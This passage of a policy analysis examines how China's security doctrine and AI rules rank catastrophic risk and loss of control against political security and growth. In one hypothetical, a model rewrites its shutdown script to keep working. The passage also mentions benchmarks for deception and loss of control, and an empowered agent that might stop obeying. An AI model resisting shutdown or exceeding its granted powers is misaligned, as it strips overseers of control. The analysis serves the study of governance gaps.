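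Security officials had other priorities. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, published in The Straits Times in September 2026, Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart before any rogue agent could kill them. Chen Yixin's warnings about threats to the regime and hostile use of AI fit that description. Qing Yuan was writing about international cooperation, where a threat to all humanity is a more natural argument than a threat to Party rule, so the subject may explain part of the contrast.

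### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

Three days after the essay appeared, Xi raised human control with US President Donald Trump when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two governments had agreed on 26 September to establish a formal dialogue on AI and planned its next session for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

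Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and just before Taiwan. Xinhua reports no reply from Trump on AI.

According to jacquesthibs, Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders thought humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government published a list of guardrails. Bessent's more specific point addresses the military danger in Qing Yuan's essay, where a machine's mistake sets off a conflict before anyone can intervene.

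In Shanghai, Xi had called for human control and then complained about overstretching national security. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes the call but not the complaint. Xi may have wanted a subject on which the two countries could agree, or he may have raised export controls in a part of the conversation that Xinhua left out. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the two sides still divided over AI chips and export controls when the meeting ended.

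The exchange also departed from Qing Yuan's advice to build trust by first cooperating on easy subjects such as weather and public health. Human control over AI is one of the most sensitive AI subjects, because any serious agreement would require each government to learn something about the other's most advanced models. By raising it with Trump, Xi treated it as a matter for the two leading AI powers to address now.

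## What the framing ranks above and below catastrophic outcomes

When Xi asked Trump in November 2026 to help keep AI under human control, no Chinese regulation required developers to check that their own models would remain under such control. The six cases show a similar gap between statements and rules. The table compares them by where catastrophe appears in the text, whether the rule is binding, whether anyone measures compliance, and which goal lost priority when goals conflicted.

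| Case | Where catastrophe appears | Does it bind? | Is compliance measured? | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures of 2023, with TC260's content standard | Nowhere in the Measures; TC260 put one warning in its 2024 requirements and soon dropped it | Yes; regulators can suspend a service | Yes, for 31 content risks | Accuracy, privacy and wider checks, but not political content |
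| Third Plenum decision of 2024 | Not named; AI oversight appears near disasters and biological risks | Party bodies and ministries, by October 2029 | Only whether an oversight system exists | No known conflict yet |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Loss of control since 2024, "catastrophic risks" since 2026 | No | No | Firm limits on open models |
| Emergency planning | AI safety in one long list of things to monitor; extreme events in general | Yes, for officials and for companies that must report | Yes, in hours of outage, people affected and money lost | Business activity during an emergency, but nothing before one |
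| AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan | Not named | Ministries and provinces; only some targets are compulsory | Adoption yes, AI safety no | A comprehensive AI law, which still has no date |
| Xi's July 2026 speech and the *Qiushi* essay | Human control in the speech, human survival in the essay | The speech sets the Party line; the essay binds nobody | No | No known conflict yet |

### Strong words in weak documents

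The documents with the strongest language generally have the least legal force. Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival in an essay that does not bind officials. TC260 mentions catastrophic risks in a framework whose first version was neither a law nor a national standard (DataGuidance, *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*). The Interim Measures, by contrast, let regulators take a product off the market, but only for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

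Timing explains some of this. The CAC wrote the Measures in 2023, and most of the strong language dates from the second half of 2026, so the rules may still be updated to match. But timing doesn't explain TC260's record, because the committee writes both the framework and the content standard. It dropped its warning about deception and self-replication from the standard, which companies use to get products approved, and later made preventing loss of control a principle of the framework, which companies are free to ignore.

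The drafters' defense that nobody had a usable test was once fair, but it is weaker now. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. According to Concordia AI, the update added a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A state body can therefore produce a score for these risks, but no regulation makes a product's approval depend on it.

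In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were generally improving, while their safety against loss of control was stagnating. Developers may be responding to what regulators check, but Chinese rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since loss of control is also the harder technical problem.

Emergency planning is the exception to the pattern because it is binding and has measurable thresholds. But those thresholds are based on damage, so they apply only long after the developer has decided to train or release the model.

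In all of these cases, officials neither ranked catastrophe against political security nor required developers to stop at a stated level of danger. When they had to choose, they made concessions to industry on general safeguards but refused to compromise on one or two points.

A more recent rule, outside the six cases, followed the same pattern. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued their final regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI reports that the draft had required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final text replaced this with a softer duty and covers fewer services, but it tightens the protection of children. Chinese regulators will evidently defend more than political content against commercial pressure. Catastrophic risk has not yet gone through such a negotiation, so nobody knows whether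 they would hold firm on it too.

### A fixed constraint or one weight among several

Putting political security first can mean two things. If political security is a fixed constraint, officials choose the policy with the greatest expected benefits, including growth and lives saved, among those that keep political risk below some limit. If it is one consideration among several, they multiply each policy's political risk by the importance they attach to it, subtract the result from the policy's expected benefits, and choose the policy that scores highest.

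Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing test results on a dangerous model with foreign scientists would cut the chance of an accident that kills 100 million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, saving 50,000 lives on average. Suppose also that the results would embarrass the leadership enough to breach the limit r. Under the constraint, officials keep the results secret, and they would do so even if sharing them saved 50 million lives on average. Under the weighting, they compare the lives saved with the added political risk multiplied by w, so a large enough catastrophe would outweigh the political risk however large w is.

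The doctrine seems to treat political security much more as a constraint than as a goal to be balanced against others. The State Council Information Office puts it ahead of every other field and doesn't say how much of it officials may give up for anything else. The drafting of the 2023 rules also fits this reading, since the political duties grew while most of the others shrank.

Enforcement is a little less strict than the doctrine. TC260 sets a 90 percent pass rate, so a model can pass while giving some politically unacceptable answers. Regulators seem to treat the survival of Party rule as non-negotiable and individual disloyal answers as a problem to minimize. This leaves some room for trade-offs even in politics, as long as nobody thinks the regime is at stake.

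The framing mostly treats development and the other kinds of security as goals to be weighed against each other, which officials should "coordinate" and give "equal emphasis". But some recent texts describe the relationship differently. Minister of state security Chen Yixin, in a September essay translated in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Taken literally, this means developing AI as fast as possible provided that security never falls below a minimum.

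TC260 uses the same structure in the 2026 framework. It says regulators should leave room for error through controlled trials (sandboxes), but hold a safety "bottom line" against dangers that include threats to human survival. On paper, then, protecting human survival is already part of a constraint, alongside national security.

Unlike the farmland rule, the AI bottom line has no numerical limit, so it rules nothing out. Officials instead have to weigh the chance of a catastrophe against adoption and growth, and they have figures only for adoption and growth.

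The doctrine can also support a different ranking, because it makes the people's security the ultimate goal. The State Council Information Office defends political security as a means to that goal. If political security matters for this reason, a policy that spared the Party some embarrassment while making extinction more likely would defeat the purpose of protecting it. An official could therefore argue, within the doctrine, that preventing extinction comes before political security.

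None of the texts in the six cases goes that far. A defender of the usual ordering might reply that only the Party can enforce limits on Chinese developers, so anything that weakens the Party makes an AI catastrophe more likely. This would be true in some situations, but as a general rule it is circular, because it treats every threat to the Party as a threat to the people before anyone has looked at the case.

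The argument from the people's security also has limits. It works best for extinction, because a disaster that killed ten million people would still leave a people and a Party, and officials would again have to weigh the harm against political losses. It gives little help in weighing a certain political loss today against a small chance of extinction, such as one in a thousand. "The people" in the doctrine are the Chinese people, so a pathogen that spread mainly abroad would count for less.

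### A model that passes on content and fails on control

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model that passes every content test. In a separate test, engineers tell the model they will shut it down before it finishes its task, and in 12 of 100 runs it rewrites the shutdown script to keep working. The table shows what the developer may do next under each instrument, as inferred from the texts.

| Instrument | Train it further | Use it internally | Release it to the public | Publish open weights |
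|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and content standard | Yes | Yes, without filing | Yes, after any required content assessment and filing | Probably; the Measures regulate services rather than files |
| Third Plenum decision | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Yes; precautions are advisory | Yes; precautions are advisory | Yes; precautions are advisory | Yes, with a warning that the developer can't repair every copy |
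| Emergency planning | Yes, until an incident or an official warning | The same | The same | The same, though copies would be hard to recall |
| AI Plus and the 15th Plan | Nothing forbids it | Encouraged in general | Encouraged in general | Encouraged in general |
| The 2026 statements, read literally | Only to repair it | Only under secure human control | Not until repaired | Not until repaired |

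Only the last row holds the model back, and no agency enforces it. Even that row is unclear on open weights, because Xi promoted open-source models in the same speech in which he called for human control. The red lines in the voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI laboratory and Concordia AI could give a firmer answer, but only if the developer had adopted them.

Regulators and developers might act more cautiously than the table suggests. The CAC could delay the filing of a model it disliked without citing a specific rule. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Developers also have their own reasons not to sell a product that resists being shut down. But a developer in a hurry could still go ahead without breaking any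 rule.

Suppose the results were swapped, and a second model accepts shutdown in all 100 runs but only 85 percent of its answers pass the content test. The developer may still train it and use it internally. To release it as a chatbot that could influence public opinion, the company has to submit an assessment, signed by its managers, showing that the model failed the content test. The regulator might well send the assessment back. The rules therefore make it harder to release a model that fails the content test, but not a model that resists its operators.

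The ranking is hardest to defend for open weights, because a mistake there is permanent. Once a shutdown-resistant model is released, anyone can copy it, and no later rule will reach all the copies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing did not see an unacceptable risk in releasing them. The article weighs this risk against the benefits of open models, which have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may earn China some goodwill.

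The inference is plausible, but the lack of an objection doesn't show that officials judged the risk acceptable. They may not have examined the models closely, or may have lacked the means to. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that Xi told the Shanghai conference the next day to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". After that, an official would have needed a very good reason to hold back an open model.

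In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li reports that GLM-5.3, whose full weights anyone can download, scored 84.5 on a part of CyberGym that tests reasoning about software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. Zhou presents the score as an achievement, but an attacker can also run one of the best models for this kind of work on private servers. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary, but AI Safety in China judged that the AI export controls China proposed in October would not end the release of open weights.

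### A home with few staff

Observers of the same record disagree about how the frame affects the handling of catastrophic risk. The most hopeful think the frame can accommodate it. In their view, the Chinese government already has a doctrine of worst-case planning, reporting chains and Party committees answerable for security, so it doesn't need a new reason to act on AI. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument when they fit frontier safety policies into the phases of Chinese emergency law.

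Chinese officials have also heard from people who take the danger seriously. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that year of losing control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference. At a dialogue alongside the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety with Chinese officials in private. People with these concerns can express them in the doctrine's terms, which officials already accept.

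China's institutions for handling catastrophic AI risk are less impressive so far. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as "potentially a kernel of important things to come", but calls Chinese work on catastrophic frontier risks otherwise "zygotic", or barely begun. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that bodies with authority over AI can lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. It describes divided bureaucracies in both the United States and China, and names at least eight Chinese players, from the CAC and the planning commission to the armed forces. The doctrine could therefore cover catastrophic risks without any single office being responsible for preventing them.

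This leads to a second view, that the frame covers so many fields that it dilutes attention to catastrophic risk. Shangguan, a scholar within the Party system, makes the general point by warning against treating too many things as security problems. AI is one of 20 fields, and loss of control is only one risk within AI. The state-affiliated think tank cited by AI Safety in China ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

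A long list doesn't have to dilute attention to each field on it. Nuclear security has been on the list since 2014. A field gets attention when it has an agency, a budget and a number that someone must report, and food security has all three, even though it shares the list with the deep sea and the polar regions. It is therefore fairly accurate to say that attention to AI catastrophe is diluted at present, but more because it lacks an agency and a number to report than because the list is long.

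### Subordinate to the Party, or to growth?

The harshest reading is that the frame ranks catastrophic risk below Party rule. Sacha Halter takes this view in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), an introduction to Chen Yixin's essay in the French review Le Grand Continent. Halter contrasts American technology executives, who were calling that month for slower research, with Chinese leaders and executives, who had said little about runaway development. Halter argues that the Party worries most about its hold on the political process. Thorbecke similarly thinks Beijing fears social division more than rogue machines.

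The greatest concern in Chen's essay, according to a report by the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026), is that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to wage "cognitive warfare", spread political rumours and inflame divisions. In 2024, Creemers made a compatible point about threats to the regime. Sheehan and Singer take TC260's growing concern about loss of control seriously, but they also note the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

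Chen's emphasis on hostile forces calls for some caution, because a minister of state security will naturally write about them, while a minister of health might have started with pathogens. In Cowhig's translation, Chen also says that AI policy must consider the well-being of all humanity. Halter's description "discreet" predates Qing Yuan's essay by two months and no longer fits the Party's main theory journal. The enforced rules support this reading and are better evidence for it than any single author.

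The release of open-weight models is the main evidence that the Party does not put control of content above everything else. As TC260 acknowledges, users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, presumably including those that keep its political answers acceptable. By letting companies release such models worldwide, the Party has accepted some loss of political control, mostly abroad, for the sake of industry and influence. It gives up less control at home, because anyone who offers an altered model to the Chinese public still has to meet the content rules.

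Growth and foreign influence explain that choice better than Party rule does. So the priority ranked above catastrophic risk depends on the product. Political security comes first for chatbots that serve the Chinese public, while development has mostly come first for the model weights themselves, and catastrophic risk has not decided the outcome for either.

### Zhu Qichao and the case for unity

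Many Chinese scholars would reject the question because they deny that development and security compete in the way a ranking implies. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), Yao Xu of Fudan University describes the aim as "two hands, both strong". Yao wants developers to build in security from the earliest stages of research, regulators to apply different levels of oversight at deployment, and operators to monitor systems afterwards. This would be a clear improvement on rules that start with public release. Yao also concedes that innovation can outrun governance and that poor governance can stifle innovation, so the two goals can conflict even on this account. Arcesati gives a more even account, in which the two goals reinforce each other and compete at the same time.

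Zhu Qichao, who directs a defence strategy think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, puts the argument in a more military context in *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025). He divides earlier research into "technological instrumentalism", which treats AI as a tool that makes security work more efficient, and "risk-originalism", which treats AI itself as a new kind of threat. Zhu thinks neither explains enough and proposes studying three things together: what AI lets a security system do, how political institutions keep control of algorithms, and how AI shifts power between states.

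Most of the essay is nevertheless about AI as a tool. Zhu describes systems that combine satellite images, sensor readings and social media to spot threats, watch borders and protect infrastructure. One foreign example is a series of American exercises in which AI helped cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. Zhu wants China to find more such uses and to make its own chips and algorithms for them.

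Zhu also acknowledges risks. In some tasks, such as blocking cyberattacks, AI already makes decisions that it once only assisted. Groups of agents may behave in ways nobody predicted, and black-box systems can make it hard to hold anyone politically accountable. Zhu sees the core contradiction as one between the growing autonomy of algorithms and the political system's control. This comes close to treating human control and Party control as one problem, which would rank loss of control very high in the doctrine.

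They are not always one problem, though. A security agency might give an AI agent wide powers to watch a border or hunt for hostile propaganda. The agent would strengthen political security while it worked, but its powers would make it more dangerous if it stopped obeying. Zhu concludes by calling for "organic unity" between security and development, but an official deciding how much power to give the agent would need to know how much present security to give up to reduce the chance of disaster later.

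Zhu's practical proposals for graded supervision and a "negative list" would help more than the call for unity. Graded supervision would set stricter rules for riskier uses. A negative list, in Chinese regulation, names things that are restricted or off limits, and Zhu proposes one for core areas of national security. Such a list could supply the limit that the AI bottom line lacks. If it included releasing a model that resists shutdown, the developer in the example would have a clear answer. But Zhu would grade systems by where people use them, and a model still in its developer's laboratory may not have a use yet.
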